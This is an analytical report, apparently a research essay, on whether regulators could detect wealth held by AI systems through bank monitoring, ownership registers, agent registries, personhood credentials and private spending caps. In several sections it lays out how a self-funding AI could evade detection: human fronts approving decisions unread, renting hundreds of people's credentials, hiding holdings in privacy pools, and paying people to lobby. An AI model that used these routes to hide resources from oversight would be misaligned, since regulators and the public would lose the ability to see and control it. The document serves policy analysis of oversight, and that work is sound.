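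*Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 EU countries provisionally seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. Both this and the 0.2% estimate imply that nearly all criminal proceeds escape seizure. The two differ partly because they cover different places and years, but also because each depends on a guess about the size of the criminal economy.

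Ronald Pol, who studies anti-money-laundering policy, was harsher in a 2020 article in the journal *Policy Design and Practice*. He calculated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. He had to rely on similar guesses about criminal proceeds, so his result isn't independent confirmation. Cost estimates are also doubtful, since some of the best-known ones come from companies that sell compliance software. One of them, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, put the worldwide cost at about $206 billion in 2023.

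To seize money, investigators have to find it, prove that it came from a crime and often persuade a foreign court to help, whereas someone tracking AI wealth only has to find it. Seizure figures also leave out any crime that monitoring deters. Pol's conclusion about crime therefore doesn't settle how well the same methods would find an AI's wealth.

The number of reports that investigators follow up is a better guide to how much monitoring finds. In its 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN, which collects these reports in the United States, received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions. Europol found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of suspicious-activity reports in the EU, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them.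 Their systems had raised about 16 million alerts in a year, from which staff filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement asked follow-up questions about 4% of the reports. If that rate applied to all 640,000, about one alert in 600 led to such questions.

The institute wants lighter rules, and a report can help an investigator who never contacts the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency say that in more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect already appeared in a bank's report. Many of those were presumably the routine cash reports, which banks file whether or not anything looks wrong. So the reports seem much more useful for learning about a known suspect than for finding a new one. Investigators looking for AI wealth would need to find new suspects, because they would start with none.

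Cryptocurrency should be easier to police, since anyone can read the ledger. CryptoPotato's *Hong Kong Explores Agentic AI to Catch Crypto Crime* reports a speech by Raymond Chan, who leads enforcement at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. He cited a Chainalysis estimate that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, 84% of it in stablecoins. *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, by the rival tracing company TRM Labs, gives $158 billion for the same year.

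The two totals are within 3% of each other, but the companies read the same ledgers and sell similar products to similar customers. Each company labels addresses as illicit and adds up what moved through them, so crimes that nobody has linked to an address don't count, and the totals rise as analysts label more. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at about $41 billion and warned that it would probably pass $50 billion.

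The totals also depend on what the companies count as crime. Hackers stole $2.87 billion in 2025, according to TRM Labs, less than 2% of the illicit total it reports. Sanctions evasion, mostly linked to Russia, accounts for far more, and TRM ties at least $39 billion to the wallets of a single network. Those payments look like any others on the ledger, and analysts call them illicit because they worked out who was behind the addresses. CryptoPotato reports that Chan said the core difficulty is connecting wallets to real identities before the money disperses.

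Chan wants banks to have an AI agent that combines blockchain analysis, customer records, scam intelligence and the power to freeze funds quickly. With such an agent, monitoring would no longer be limited by human attention, a limit that Buterin thinks has protected people. A hostile AI would also have good reason to take over the agent.

### Looking for crime in lawful money

Money launderers must disguise money that has no lawful explanation, and transaction monitoring is designed to detect the patterns this leaves, such as deposits just under a reporting limit. An AI that sells translations has an invoice for every payment. It can receive the money in one account, leave it there and pay tax on it, so a bank looking for signs of disguise would find none.

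According to TRM Labs, investigators trace an AI agent's crime back to people by asking who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent, who benefited, and whether whoever deployed it was negligent, reckless or acting on purpose. Asking who benefited works well in ordinary crime. Drug dealers want to spend their money eventually, so following it for long enough tends to lead to a house, a car or an exchange account in somebody's name. Following the money of a program that funds itself leads to a hosting company that only sold it a service.

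An AI that acts through a company is even harder to notice, because its payments are the company's payments. The small firm in the first section, whose director approves trades without reading them, would send its broker the same orders whether the director or the model had chosen them. People might also hold money for an AI willingly, because they share its aims or want the pay. Their bank would see a real customer receiving what look like wages. Complaints from victims sometimes help banks catch people who lend their accounts to criminals, but here nobody has lost anything.

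An April 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) note on AI agents in payments warns that fraud models rely on patterns of human behaviour and stop working when agents make the payments. Forty purchases in a minute at four in the morning used to suggest a stolen card, but may now mean that someone asked an agent to furnish a flat. Banks will have to adjust their systems to treat such activity as normal, or they will keep blocking legitimate customers. After that change, machine-like speed will no longer help anyone find an AI that holds money for itself.

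### A million false alarms

Because AI-controlled accounts are probably rare, even a very accurate test would mostly flag accounts that AIs don't control. Suppose there are one billion accounts worldwide and AIs control 1,000 of them. A test that catches 99% of the AI-controlled accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would correctly flag 990 accounts and wrongly flag about a million. A flagged account would therefore have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being AI-controlled.

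The general formula for the chance that a flagged account really is AI-controlled is:

$$P = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f(1-p)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of AI accounts that the test catches (0.99 in the example), $f$ is the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags (0.001), and $p$ is the share of all accounts that AIs control (one in a million). Catching all AI accounts instead of 99% would add only ten accounts to the list. The false-flag rate $f$ matters much more, and it would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million before half the flags were right.

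A test with these numbers could still be useful. If an analyst needed an hour for each flag, 500 analysts could get through a million flags in a year. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey already employed about 14,000 people on this kind of work. A government that believed the 990 AIs were dangerous would consider 500 salaries worth paying.

But an hour is only long enough to check that a customer's documents are in order, and an AI's human front would pass that check. Finding out who decides how the money is used might take a week of interviews and records. That would require 20,000 analysts, and a million innocent people would be investigated. Some would find it hard to show that they, and not their software, make the decisions. A flag could reasonably start an inquiry, but nobody should freeze an account because of one.

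A second test of the flagged accounts would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same accuracy, it would leave 980 AIs and about 1,000 false flags. But two tests based on payment patterns would make similar mistakes. Both would flag a freelancer who lets an agent run her finances, for example. A useful second test would need a different kind of evidence, such as a conversation with the customer.

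The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. Developers usually train a detector on confirmed cases, but nobody has a collection of bank accounts that AIs are known to hold for themselves. Lawful automation is also growing. The Block's *Binance Intelligence* cites the exchange's research that automated trades made up 3.14% of its volume in the week ending 19 October 2026. Requests to Binance's connection for AI tools passed a million a day in mid-October, nearly nine times the level of a month earlier. These figures come from a company promoting its agent business, and a share of trading volume isn't a share of customers. Still, if 1% of a billion account holders used agents, a test that detected agents but couldn't tell whom they served would falsely flag ten million of them.

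### What a register of owners records

A beneficial ownership registry could narrow the search by showing who owns or controls each company. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to give this information to FinCEN, which expected reports from more than 32 million companies. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there to report. Banks still ask new corporate customers about their owners, but a company that holds only cryptocurrency may never open a bank account.

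The EU went further and required member states to open their registers to the public, until the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022. In the case, which concerned Luxembourg's register, one company owner argued that publishing his details could expose him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. This is close to Buterin's argument for private payments. The court held that letting anyone search the register seriously interfered with private life and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Authorities kept their access, and the court accepted that journalists and campaigners working on financial crime had a legitimate interest in the data.

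Officials would do most of the searching for AI wealth, so losing public access matters less than losing the American data. Britain, meanwhile, has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025, with existing directors phased in over the following year. This makes it harder to invent a director, but it doesn't reveal whether a real director plays any part in running the company.

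Even complete registers would miss an AI that controls a company, because of how they define owners and controllers. The American rule covered anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or had "substantial control" over it, including people who make its important decisions. It applied only to individuals, so it would not have covered a model that ran a company. Under EU law, if no one can identify a person who owns or controls the company, the company must list its senior managers instead. The register will therefore contain a human name even if no human is in control, and an investigator can't tell from the entry that this is the case.

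Governments could fix part of this cheaply by adding a question to the form that asks whether software decides how the company uses assets above some amount, say $1 million, without a person reviewing each decision. Many hedge funds and trading firms would say yes, so the answer wouldn't identify dangerous companies. But a false declaration would be an offence, which would give the police grounds to look at the company's records even if all its money was lawful. The answers would also add up to a public total, like the pension fund figures suggested in the third section. Both would have the same weakness, because a director who clicks "approve" all day could claim to review each decision.

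### Registers of agents

Most of the work on know-your-agent (KYA) checks dates from 2026 and is mainly meant to let useful agents make payments safely. It mostly does not address how to find agents that stay outside the system.

Singapore's scheme is the most detailed. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, together with banks and technology companies, published a paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). As Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains, it puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Suppose a company's agent wants to pay a $40,000 invoice, and the company has told its bank that a person must approve anything above $25,000. The payment would go through four parts of the system:

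1. **Agent identity.** The bank's software matches the proposed payment to a registered agent and checks the agent's registry entry, before it considers anything else.
2. **Controls repository.** It looks up the rules that apply, which may come from the law, the bank's policies and the customer's own instructions. Here it finds the $25,000 limit.
3. **Disposition engine.** It chooses one of four outcomes: deny the payment, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it. This payment goes to a person.
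4. **Audit log.** It adds the decision to a record that nobody can quietly alter.

A structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision is passed along through these steps. This is far more useful for tracking AI wealth than a list of payments. A bank could use it to add up how much money each registered agent controls and count how often the people asked to approve escalated payments reject them. If a director had approved all 4,000 payments escalated to them, a regulator would have good reason to suspect that the agent was in charge. The authority hasn't proposed using the data this way, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the paper isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't anticipate any.

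The British government asked two bankers, Rees of Starling Bank and Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, to act as independent "AI champions" for finance. It has accepted the recommendations in their *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the tenth of which calls for a "trust framework" for payments by agents. The framework would settle who is liable for an agent's payments, set standards for identifying agents, and let machines authenticate each other safely. Under the plan, industry would lead on standards first, and the government would change the law where necessary. That is sensible for shopping agents, since banks know where the practical difficulties are. But banks lose money to fraud and disputed payments and not to a well-behaved agent with a growing balance, so the standards they write will probably concentrate on fraud and disputes.

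The IMF note comes closer to proposing a registry. It suggests that regulators consider moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent rules, under which financial bots would need verifiable identities linked to legal entities. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, has published a working paper along similar lines. The IMF also describes "mandates", signed statements of what a user allows an agent to do. Most payment law is based on someone authorising each payment, but an agent with a broad mandate may make hundreds that nobody specifically approved.

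Mandates could help with the boundary problem from the first section, because an agent told to book a train and one told to invest someone's savings may look alike on the ledger but have different mandates. A regulator who wanted to measure AI wealth could ask banks for the total held under very broad mandates. This would give a first estimate, though it would be too high because some owners watch their agents closely.

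The standards for this are new. The IMF treats one of them, AP2, as the main way to carry mandates, but *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, found that AP2 had no widely adopted implementation as of early 2026. It describes ERC-8004, a proposal for identifying agents on Ethereum, as a draft with limited deployment. The survey also includes a four-level scale of autonomy that a register could use. At level 0 the agent only advises, at level 1 people approve exceptions, at level 2 they review its work periodically, and at level 3 they only set broad goals and limits. Agents holding AI wealth would mostly be at levels 2 and 3.

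*What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent*, by the identity company Incode, argues that the IMF's preferred standards verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind them. Incode sells checks on humans, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the gap is real because a stolen mandate would look valid. Verifying the human behind an AI's wealth would prevent theft and help a victim find someone to sue, but it would not show whether the human was still making the decisions.

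Exchanges already face this limit. In August 2026 Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, launched Agent OS, which lets customers connect AI tools to their accounts (Binance 2026). A customer can give each agent its own subaccount, set its permissions and cut it off at any time. Binance applies its controls to the orders that agents place, but says that how an agent gathers information and makes decisions is "not visible to Binance" because this happens in software the customer chose. The exchange therefore knows what each subaccount bought, but not whether the customer wanted it. Agents can't see the customer's email address or identity documents, which protects this information if an agent is hijacked.

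Subaccounts would at least make agents' money easy to count. Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* reports that at least ten brokers and software suppliers connected AI agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026, and that all of them kept the clients' funds separate. If each firm published the total in such accounts every quarter, the public would learn how fast it was growing without any customer losing privacy. The total would include a lot of money that people still control, and would miss money held by agents that customers connected in other ways.

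### Agents that nobody registers

Registers of AI agents include only the agents that someone registers. An operator who wants access to a bank's services will register its agent, but nobody will register the abandoned program from the first section, and no bank is involved in its self-hosted wallet to require it. The IMF describes wallet software that enforces spending limits and approvals automatically, but whoever holds the keys decides whether to use it.

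Agents might sort themselves, as depositors do in a privacy pool. If shops, exchanges and other agents dealt only with registered agents, an unregistered one might stand out as a thief does in the pool.

The comparison fails because an unregistered agent, unlike the thief, can pass as a person, and nobody expects people to have agent credentials. A website can reject unregistered agents only if it can detect them, and a program that doesn't identify itself will look like a human customer. Closing this gap would require all customers to prove that they are human, including those who have never used an agent. Everybody would then bear the burden of finding a few hidden programs, which d/acc supporters oppose. Websites could use proof of personhood that keeps people anonymous and reveals much less about them than a passport does, but a willing human could still lend a credential to an AI.

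Registration still has some value against hidden agents. If most ordinary agents registered, investigators would have fewer unregistered agents to examine, and could rule out many innocent explanations for a suspicious one they had already found. This only works if registration is cheap and harmless. If it meant higher fees or a public record of every purchase, honest users would avoid it too, and investigators would learn nothing from an agent being unregistered.

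### Where money turns into power

An AI has to buy something to do harm with its wealth, so governments could leave most payments alone and check a few kinds of purchase, starting with computing. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. Their main concern was developers training advanced models, but the same check would apply to an AI renting computing for itself.

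Base rates are much more favorable to detection among large renters of AI computing. Suppose 20,000 customers worldwide rent more than $1 million of it a month, and AIs secretly control 20 of them. The table shows the results of the same test as before for these customers, for all accounts, and for accounts holding more than $1 million. All the population figures are invented.

| Who gets checked | How many | AI-controlled | AIs found | False flags |
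|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every account | 1 billion | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000,000 |
| Accounts above $1 million | 10 million | 100 | 99 | 10,000 |
| Large buyers of computing | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Among the large buyers, half of the flags are correct. A regulator wouldn't really need the test, because it could visit all 20,000 buyers. Most of them would be companies, universities and government bodies, so the checks would reveal very little about anyone's private life. Sellers could also act on what they learned by refusing to supply the machines, whereas someone who finds a Bitcoin balance can only watch it.

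The drawback is that the check comes late and misses small purchases, including the second server that could make an agent harder to stop. Lowering the threshold to $100 a month would bring in students and hobbyists and move the numbers back towards those in the first row. A lighter check would suit small purchases better, such as requiring hosting companies to record a verified customer without passing the records on. Identity checks did hold up the older models in the self-copying tests described earlier, but they would slow agents down more than stop them, because networks that rent out machines without accounts would not apply them.

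A check on buyers lets a government single out an opponent, whereas Buterin's weekly signatures would cover all industrial machines at once. Limiting the rule to very large purchases reduces this danger, as would an independent court to hear appeals. But a supporter of d/acc could accept the limit on computing and still object to a list of who may buy it.

Exchanges already provide another checkpoint. Lawyers, landlords and advertising companies mostly want ordinary money, so an AI with a large cryptocurrency balance would often have to convert some of it through an exchange, which would check its customer. The finding that 84% of illicit volume moves in stablecoins means that a few issuers could in principle freeze most of it, but also that the threat of freezing hasn't deterred criminals. To identify AI wealth, an exchange would still need a reason to ask who was making the customer's decisions,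 and the checkpoint weakens as more suppliers accept cryptocurrency directly.

Company formation would be the third place to look, because a company can open bank accounts, sign leases and own property, which a program can't do. The extra question about software decisions should be asked at this point. Most people rarely form a company, and officials already keep records when they do, so asking would intrude on far fewer people than reading their payments.

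The checks are weakest against attempts to buy influence. An AI that wanted a law changed could pay lobbyists, sponsor research, buy advertisements or support candidates. Many countries require lobbyists to name their clients and campaigns to name large donors, and those rules could also require disclosure of AI control. But money can reach a campaign through a company or charity whose own donors stay private. Smaller payments are even harder to detect. If an AI hired 300 people at $2,000 a month to write and organise for a cause, it would spend $7.2 million a year without making any purchase large enough to trigger a check. Monitoring every payment would probably miss this too, because the bank's records would show 300 people receiving modest pay from a registered company.

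## Whether private proofs could reveal AI control and total holdings

Transaction monitoring collects everybody's payments and then tries to work out who is behind them. With a private proof, the payer would instead have to prove one fact before a payment went through, and the seller would learn only that fact. Privacy Pools use such proofs to screen for stolen money, so perhaps other proofs could reveal facts about wealth held by AI systems.

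Tracking AI wealth would require knowing where the money came from, who or what decides how to spend it, and how much that decision-maker holds in total. Most of the relevant research is about fraud, fake accounts and money laundering, so applying it to AI wealth is largely inference.

### Where the money came from

Suppose that D4, one of the nine honest deposits in the ten-deposit pool, belongs to a program that funds itself by selling translations. The company that keeps the list of approved deposits looks at the address behind D4, finds forty small payments from ordinary customers and no link to any theft, and approves the deposit. The program later withdraws 1 ETH to a new address and correctly proves that the money came from one of D1 to D9.

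The program has used the pool as the pool's designers intended, and it is now hidden among eight people who don't know it is there.

The pool also makes the program's total holdings harder to see. Suppose the program deposits $30,000 from one public address and withdraws it in thirty lots of $1,000, each to a new address. Nobody can easily connect these addresses, and each withdrawal carries a valid proof of clean origin.

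The list-keeper could respond by approving only deposits that come with proof of a human owner, but that would require proving who controls the funds, which is much harder than proving where they came from.

### Proof that a person exists

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out how proof of personhood could work across the internet. Their credential relies on two things that AI systems can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. A typical system would work in three steps:

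1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might use identity documents, a biometric such as an iris scan, or vouching by people who have already enrolled.
2. **Use.** When a website asks, the holder's phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential. It also sends a repeat-proof code, like the one in the passport poll, so nobody can open a thousand accounts with one credential.
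3. **Renewal.** Credentials expire, or holders have to show now and then that they still control them. This limits the harm from theft and sale.

The codes that one person sends to two websites look unrelated, even if the websites and the issuer compare their records. Adler and colleagues also want there to be several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. A person could then hold one credential from each issuer.

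A private payment system could demand such a credential from every user, and the translating program would then need a human accomplice to join. But the credential shows only that a person enrolled, not what the person did afterwards. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service doesn't limit how often one credential can verify accounts. People would pass the check and hand the verified accounts to AI systems, much as people now solve CAPTCHA puzzles for bots for a fraction of a cent each.

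A website that bans AI users would have trouble noticing the handover. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as an account that is active at all hours, but a program could easily avoid that sign by logging off every night.

The proposal doesn't treat every handover of a credential as abuse, either. It would let a person use the credential to vouch for an AI assistant. If the assistant misbehaves, the website suspends the person's credential, and the person can't simply come back with another assistant. An AI acting under a human's credential is therefore often a sign that the system is working properly.

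### Proof that an agent has permission

Another approach is to label AI systems. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system a unique identifier, with information attached such as its safety tests, past incidents and the company that runs it. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance records.

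An ID could also link an agent to any copies it makes of itself, which would help track AI wealth. If an agent made 50 copies and each saved $2,000, no single account would attract attention, but linked IDs would show that the copies held $100,000 in total.

Digital signatures and similar tools can help someone who receives an AI agent's ID check that it arrived unaltered, that its claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. The recipient also has to trust the author, and signatures can't establish that trust. Chan and colleagues leave open how IDs would work for AI systems that people run on their own machines, which is where a program evading identification would probably be. They recommend only limited experiments for now. They think an ID requirement makes most sense for certain uses, including large financial transactions, but they would still give agents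 without IDs some access to services.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, comes closer to the question of who decides. It suggests that a certificate could state how much autonomy an agent is permitted. If it were true, a certificate stating that a person reviews every payment would be very useful to a regulator.

The same paper gives the example of TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. An outside study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from certification. Likewise, a director who never reads the trades a model proposes would have good reason to obtain a certificate of human review.

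*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes linking a person to an AI agent with three digital records. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a mandate that refers to the first two and has an expiry time. A shop can use these records to check that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that the person allowed this kind of purchase.

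In the simplest version, shops would check the records with a central login provider, which could log everywhere the agent went. South and colleagues point to signed credentials that users keep themselves as a more private alternative. An airline could then confirm that the agent may spend up to $400 on a flight without seeing the rest of its instructions.

Newer proposals add running totals. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves money against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before it issues a single-use permission to pay. If an agent with $1,000 left tries to make two $600 payments at the same moment, only one goes through. Agents with many owners are harder to handle. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system in which an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as one independent chain of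 permission remains valid. That suits an office assistant, but a self-funding program with ten human backers would keep its access even if nine of them withdrew permission.

All these records concern permission, and a person can permit an agent to do whatever it likes with $1 million.

### Why a valid signature doesn't show who decided

Three of the cases from earlier sections would look alike to a seller who asked for both a personhood credential and a signed delegation:

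| Case | Personhood credential | Signed permission | Who decides how to use the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's agent buys a flight for under $400 | Valid | Valid | The customer |
| A model picks a company's trades and the director approves them unread | Valid | Valid | The model |
| A self-funding program borrows a stranger's credential and signature | Valid | Valid | The program |

A digital signature depends only on a key and a message. Ana could sign a $5,000 payment after an afternoon's thought, sign it after a glance, or let software use her key while she sleeps. All three signatures would be equally valid, and no recipient could tell from the signature how it was made.

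The payment system could require a fingerprint for each payment, which would rule out the sleeping case. The fingerprint would show that Ana was there, but she might still not have read the request. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many permission requests start approving them without checking them properly. If an agent sent Ana 200 requests a day and she spent five seconds on each, she would spend about 17 minutes a day approving payments, and the agent would make every important decision.

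It is easier to prove that an AI did decide. Allen and colleagues explain that some computing systems can certify that a particular program produced a particular output. An agent running on sealed hardware, as tee_hee_he did, could use this to prove that only its own code can move the money in a wallet. Some agents would have reason to prove this, because customers may fear that the developer will steal their deposits. Regulators could count these agents with almost no loss of anyone's privacy.

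Proving the reverse, that no AI made the decision, seems infeasible. Ana could ask a model on another machine what to do and type in the answer herself, leaving nothing for a proof to check. Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit on oracles, the services that bring outside data onto a blockchain. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is correct.

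### Counting payments in private

If a payment system can't tell human money from AI money, it could limit how much any one person can move privately. Cryptographers began designing such limits long before there were AI agents, mainly to curb tax evasion and money laundering.

Jan Camenisch, Susan Hohenberger and Anna Lysyanskaya published an early design in 2006, in *Balancing Accountability and Privacy Using E-Cash*. It uses electronic coins that a bank issues and can't trace. A user stays anonymous unless she spends the same coin twice or exceeds a public limit with any one merchant. Suppose the limit at a car dealer is 100 coins. In outline, it works like this:

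1. The bank signs a digital wallet that contains the user's identity and some secret numbers, without seeing the secret numbers.
2. For each coin, her software calculates a code from a secret, the dealer's name and a counter. It proves that the counter is between 1 and 100 without revealing it.
3. It also attaches her identity, scrambled with a mask that depends on the same counter.
4. She has no unused counter left for the 101st coin, so she has to repeat one. The dealer or bank sees the same code twice, and the two scrambled identities together reveal who she is.

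The last step is school algebra. Suppose her identity is the number 7 and the mask for a certain counter is 3. The dealer picks a new number $R$ for each coin, and her software returns:

$$y = 7 + 3R$$

If $R$ is 2, the dealer receives 13. The dealer can't work out her identity from this, because an identity of 9 with a mask of 2 would also produce 13. If she repeats the counter and the dealer's new number is 5, the dealer receives 22. The answer rose by 9 while $R$ rose by 3, so the mask must be 3 and the identity must be 7. The real scheme does the equivalent with numbers too large to guess. It can optionally expose her other activity too if she breaks the limit.

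A limit for each merchant doesn't cap the total, since someone could spend up to the limit at a thousand merchants. UTT, a 2022 design by Alin Tomescu and colleagues, instead gives each registered user a monthly "anonymity budget" that covers private payments to everyone. The budget is a permission and not a sum of money. If $b$ is the hidden amount of budget left and $w$ is the payment, the user proves that

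$$0 \leq w \leq b, \qquad b' = b - w$$

and carries the new hidden budget $b'$ to the next payment. As in a privacy pool, a one-time code retires the old one.

For example, Ana has a budget of $10,000 a month. She pays a clinic $3,000 and a lawyer $5,000, and then wants to pay $4,000 for a course. Her software can't produce a valid proof for the whole amount because she has only $2,000 of budget left. She can pay $2,000 privately and wait a month to pay the rest. Her private payments reveal to the network only that she is within the limit. UTT lets operators make payments over the limit public or apply their own auditing rules to them.

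Personhood credentials give Ana unrelated-looking codes at the clinic and the lawyer's office, so no outsider could add up her payments. The software on her device solves this problem by adding them up, and the proof prevents it from reporting a false total.

In 2019 the European Central Bank described a similar idea called "anonymity vouchers". An anti-money-laundering authority would issue them at regular intervals to every user of a digital currency, and each user could then transfer a limited amount without the authority seeing it. Platypus, a 2022 design by Karl Wüst and colleagues, can also limit how much money a user holds.

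A cap on holdings is closer to what people who fear AI wealth want, because a cap on spending would not stop a program from earning $1 million a month and saving it. But a holdings cap works only for money inside the system. Ana can prove that she has at least $50,000 by adding up accounts she controls. To prove that she has at most $50,000, she would have to show that she has no other accounts. She can do that only if the system attaches every unit of its currency to a credential, and even then the proof would not cover any Bitcoin she owns.

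Even a closed system wouldn't reveal a rich AI's total holdings. It would show that every user was below the cap, but an AI above the cap would look like many different people, each below it.

### Renting 834 people

Suppose a system lets each credential move up to $10,000 a month privately, or $120,000 a year. An AI would need about 834 credentials to move $100 million through it in a year. If people rented out their credentials for $200 a month, renting them all for the year would cost about $2 million, or 2% of the money moved.

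In general, if the AI moves $W$ dollars a year, the monthly cap is $c$ and the monthly rent is $r$, then the number of credentials $N$ and the yearly cost are:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{W}{12c} \right\rceil, \qquad \text{cost} = 12rN \approx W \times \frac{r}{c}$$

Rent takes up a share of roughly $r/c$ of the money, however rich the AI is. The table shows how this share varies. The rents in it are invented, because the real price would depend on penalties and on how many people were willing.

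| Monthly cap | Credentials needed | Cost at $50 rent | Cost at $200 rent | Cost at $1,000 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 8,334 | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| $10,000 | 834 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 84 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |

A low cap makes evasion harder, but it also exposes ordinary people's payments. Many tenants couldn't pay their rent or a hospital bill in private under a $1,000 cap, while a $100,000 cap would rarely restrict anyone, including the AI.

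Rents could be very low, because someone who spends $800 of a $10,000 budget gives up nothing by renting out the rest. If a person can get a credential from each of several issuers, as Adler and colleagues recommend, the AI needs fewer people. With five issuers that each grant a full budget, 167 people could supply 834 credentials. The issuers could prevent this by checking for duplicates among themselves, but that would create something like the single central issuer that Adler and colleagues want to avoid.

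Designers can make credentials harder to lend, for instance by tying them to something else the owner values, so that handing over one means handing over both. But the owner can keep the phone that holds the credential and approve the program's requests on it.

Recruitment is probably the weakest part of the AI's plan. If each of the 834 people had a 0.5% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is:

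$$1 - 0.995^{834} \approx 98\%$$

An informer would expose only their own $120,000, since the privacy that protects honest users also hides the other 833. But the informer could say who had approached them and how. Police could also pose as people with credentials to rent, as they do in other illegal markets. Heavy penalties for renting would raise both the price of renting credentials and the number of informers, without anyone having to inspect strangers' payments.

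A cap on holdings per credential would cost the AI somewhat more. If each credential could hold $50,000, hiding $100 million would take 2,000 credentials and $4.8 million a year in rent. Ordinary investment returns might roughly cover that 4.8% annual cost.

A spending limit would give no early warning of AI wealth, because an agent that earns $200 a week fits easily within its developer's own budget. At best, the limit would make large fortunes more expensive to hide and require the help of more people, who might reveal them.

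### Sellers who don't ask

These proofs bind only people and programs that deal with someone who demands them. Chan and colleagues make this point about agent IDs, which are useless unless other parties recognise them. They contrast IDs with oversight layers, which flag an agent's actions so that a person can step in. A company can benefit from installing an oversight layer even if nobody else does.

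Banks check their customers, but nobody checks the users of self-hosted wallets. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to experiment first in decentralised finance, which runs on smart contracts, because they can already trade there without opening an account, but doesn't argue that decentralised finance is safer.

It is tempting to ask what share of sellers would have to demand proofs, but the answer depends on how easily a program can switch. Suppose 50 companies rent out interchangeable computing, and each has a 90% chance of demanding proof. The chance that at least one doesn't is:

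$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

To bring that chance down to 10%, each company would need a 99.8% chance of demanding proof. Real companies don't decide independently, because one law can bind all the sellers in a country, but another country can just as easily exempt all of its sellers.

The share of capacity covered by proof requirements matters more than the number of sellers that demand proofs. If the world rented $200 billion of computing a year and sellers with 1% of it did not demand proofs, they could supply $2 billion, enough for twenty AIs that each spent $100 million. Sellers with close to 100% of computing capacity would therefore need to demand proofs. The same is true of exchanges, because a program needs only one that is willing to convert its cryptocurrency and big enough to handle the amount. Hardly any ordinary shops would need to demand proofs, since a program has little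 use for what they sell.

Rules that cover only some sellers could still make evasion more expensive if the sellers who don't check credentials charged more. But if unverified computing cost 30% extra and renting someone else's credential cost 2%, a program would rent the credential and buy from the sellers who check. Extending the rules to the remaining few sellers would then achieve very little.

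Proofs are hardest to enforce when the payees are people. If an AI hired 300 supporters at $2,000 a month each, every one of them would have to refuse money that arrived without a proof. Even if they did, the AI could pay them all by renting 60 credentials for a total of $12,000 a month. It could also pay one person to hire the rest. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with IDs and compare it to an adult buying alcohol for minors.

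Near-total coverage would also exclude people who lack official identification. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If 99.8% of sellers demanded proofs that rested on government documents, many of these people couldn't buy things online, while the AI could. Courts may object too. India's Supreme Court has ruled that banks can't make the country's biometric identity number a condition of opening an account.

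### What exists and what is only on paper

Proofs of clean origin are already in use, through 0xbow's pools and Railgun. Personhood credentials are also in use, although Adler and colleagues don't judge whether existing systems meet all the requirements they set. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, while its rival Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. British Columbia's government issues a similar credential. Developers have also built working prototypes that turn an existing passport or identity card into a private credential.

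AI agents can already make payments. Mao and colleagues reviewed agent payment systems in early 2026 and rated the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the Tempo blockchain, as the most mature because it runs on a live network. But a receipt from such a system shows that somebody paid, and the payer can be any program with funds. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does identify agents to merchants.

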